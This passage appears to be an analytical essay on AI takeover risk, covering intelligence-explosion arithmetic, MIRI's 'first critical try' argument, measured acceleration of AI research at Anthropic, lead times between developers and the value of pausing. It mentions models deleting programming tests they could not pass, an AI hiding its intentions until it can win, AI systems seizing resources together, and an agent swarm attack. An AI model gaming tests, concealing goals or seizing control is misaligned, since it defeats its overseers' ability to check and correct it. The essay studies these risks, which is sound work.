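The need to build factories and power stations would hold back AI research less if most of the progress came from software, such as more efficient ways to train models. If AI systems did the research, better software would also make them better researchers. It is unclear whether this feedback would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

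Let λ be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and its output rises in proportion to that efficiency. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/λ − 1)

times as long as the one before. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and ten of them take about as long as six would have taken at the original pace. If λ is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer, and ten take as long as 53 would have. Progress accelerates only if λ is above 1, and if λ is only slightly above 1, the acceleration starts gently.

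In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimate about a 60 per cent chance that this feedback would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period at about 20 per cent.

The main objection is that AI researchers need computers for their experiments, and more researchers don't create more chips. More efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers would waste fewer experiments. Both would help as long as small experiments are a good guide to how large models behave. If they aren't, each important idea will need a long and costly test.

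Sotala points out that the limits to prediction don't imply that an AI would take long to go from below human ability to above it.

### The first critical try

Engineers usually make a new machine safe by finding out how it fails. They crash test cars, change the design and test again. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that this method stops working once an AI can take over. If such an AI has the wrong goals, people may not survive to learn from the mistake, so they have to get its goals right on the "first critical try".

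The argument assumes that some AI will eventually be able to take over if it tries. It also assumes that earlier tests can't show how the AI will behave then, because an AI that couldn't win has good reason to act harmlessly. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

There may be no clear moment when the critical try begins, because an AI's chance of success would probably rise from one model to the next, and developers might not know when their models had become dangerous. Even if the first dangerous model didn't attempt a takeover, a later one might. If developers released 20 models that could take over, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of trying, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that at least one tried.

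People could try to keep any single AI from becoming strong enough to take over. But if they relied on other AI systems to restrain each one, all those systems together might be strong enough. The systems would not need to agree on a plan, because if they shared a flaw from similar training, they might all start seizing resources within a few weeks of one another.

The comments under *The Problem* contain a long argument about whether gradual progress would solve this. It began with MIRI's claim that AI far surpasses people almost as soon as it can do a task at all. MIRI's example was Go, where programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best in about a year. A critic answered that the claim was false for chess, mathematics, essays and programming. One of MIRI's defenders admitted that the wording was hyperbolic and suggested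 saying instead that within "a handful of years" people usually can't compete.

Developers could spend those few years studying systems about as capable as people and using them for safety research. One critic thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely.

Another defender replied with a story about raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, what people learn from it as a baby has to work the first time on a dragon big enough to burn the city down. If 24 things change as the dragon grows, and people see early signs of 12 and anticipate another six, the remaining six will still surprise them.

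The critic agreed that the two situations differ but didn't accept that the lessons would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so MIRI would have to show that these particular differences matter. The most worrying difference is that an AI may hide its intentions until it can win. Still, if developers raised capability slowly and their safety methods kept working, the critic would expect those methods to work at the next step too. The defender doubted that developers would be so careful, since models were already deleting programming tests they couldn't pass and there had been no worldwide halt to deal with the problem.

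The critic seems right that surviving many small steps is better evidence than surviving none, but small steps help only if developers stop when something goes wrong. Developers have at least had failures to learn from. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives the July attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons to slow down. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

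### How much AI research AI does now

Amodei's other reason is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. Most of the detailed evidence comes from his own company. In June, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported on how much of Anthropic's production code its model Claude was writing. According to *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025.

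Favaro and Clark also report that models can complete increasingly long software tasks, measured by how long they take a person. In March 2024 Claude could do tasks of about four minutes. A year later it could do tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. The length had been doubling about every seven months, and now doubles about every four.

Research involves more than code and well-defined tasks. In September Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). It rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work*, 2026). EconoTimes also reports the investor Ben Horowitz's view that models don't yet meet four conditions for building improved successors.

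METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Its researchers saw internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. More computing power for training did not explain the speedup.

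The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

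If the central estimate is right, a three-month lead now represents about as much progress as a six-month lead used to. This speedup is still far from a fast takeoff. Code output has grown eightfold while progress has only about doubled, which suggests that writing code was not the main limit. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does nearly all the research.

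The finding surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's projection extrapolates from a short series of Anthropic's own ratings, and the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate.

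In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How far apart the developers are

Gaps between developers matter more when AI progress is faster. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so they probably trail the leaders by a similar amount.

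A six-month lead would give an expected score of 70 per cent if AI gained 25 Elo points a month, and 97 per cent if it gained 100. Nobody knows how many points a month AI gains in a contest for power. If progress sped up, though, defenders who rely on open-weight models could go from slightly weaker to nearly helpless even if they stayed the same number of months behind.

The leading companies are also further ahead than their released models show. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that these companies have stronger unreleased models and use them with far more computing power than the public can. A hospital or an electricity company might therefore face an attacker whose lead over its own tools is much larger than the gap between leading developers.

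Having several companies close together in AI capability would protect people only if the rivals' systems helped people. Close competition also gives each company a reason to skip tests, since a month of caution could let a rival take the lead.

### What a delay would buy

Slowing down could give people more chances to correct mistakes, but not every delay slows the most dangerous work. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues, so the company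 can use better methods when pretraining resumes.

A waiting period aims at the feedback itself, by stopping a new model from helping to build the next one for a fixed time. Anthropic has said that it will try a period of 14 days, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90. Lifland compares the median delays that each would cause if companies kept to it throughout takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
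|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The longer period is assumed to start in January 2027 and to cover every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. All the estimates are very uncertain.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that six generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if each 14-day wait delayed progress by its full length, six of them would add only 12 weeks.

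Estimates of how much time people need also differ. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. By either estimate, the delays Anthropic has adopted so far are much too short.

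### When skill would decide the outcome

The earlier table assumed equal resources, but an AI that depends on people for electricity and chips starts with a handicap. If that handicap is worth H rating points, the AI's effective lead is gL − H. With H set at 1,000 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, the expected scores change a great deal:

| Points gained per month | Lead | Score with equal resources | Score with the handicap |
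|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 months | 61% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3 months | 85% | 2% |
| 400 | 1 month | 91% | 3% |
| 400 | 3 months | 99.9% | 76% |
| 100 | 12 months | 99.9% | 76% |
| 400 | 12 months | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Skill would largely decide the contest if progress were very fast, one developer's AI were many months ahead, and the decisive steps depended little on the physical world. Good luck during the contest would then hardly help the defenders. The important factors would be the AI's goals and whether chance had put that developer so far ahead.

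If capable rivals were only weeks behind, even very fast progress might not decide the contest. The outcome would depend on which side the rivals' AI systems took, and a chance event such as an outage or an employee's suspicion could change it. Such events could also change the outcome when an AI is far ahead but still needs people to keep it running. Its advantage in skill and its lack of resources may then roughly cancel out, and chance matters most when the two sides are closely matched.

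With slower progress and strong bottlenecks, a single attempt would probably fail. The danger would come from many attempts, or from people gradually handing over the resources that had kept them safe. In the formula, H would shrink each year, even if nobody's lead grew.

In late 2026 the leading developers are closely matched, their pace of progress has perhaps doubled, and their systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Under these conditions, luck and human mistakes could still decide whether a takeover attempt succeeds. If AI research accelerates as sharply as Todd's extrapolation implies, that could change within a year or two, and sooner for contests fought entirely on computers.
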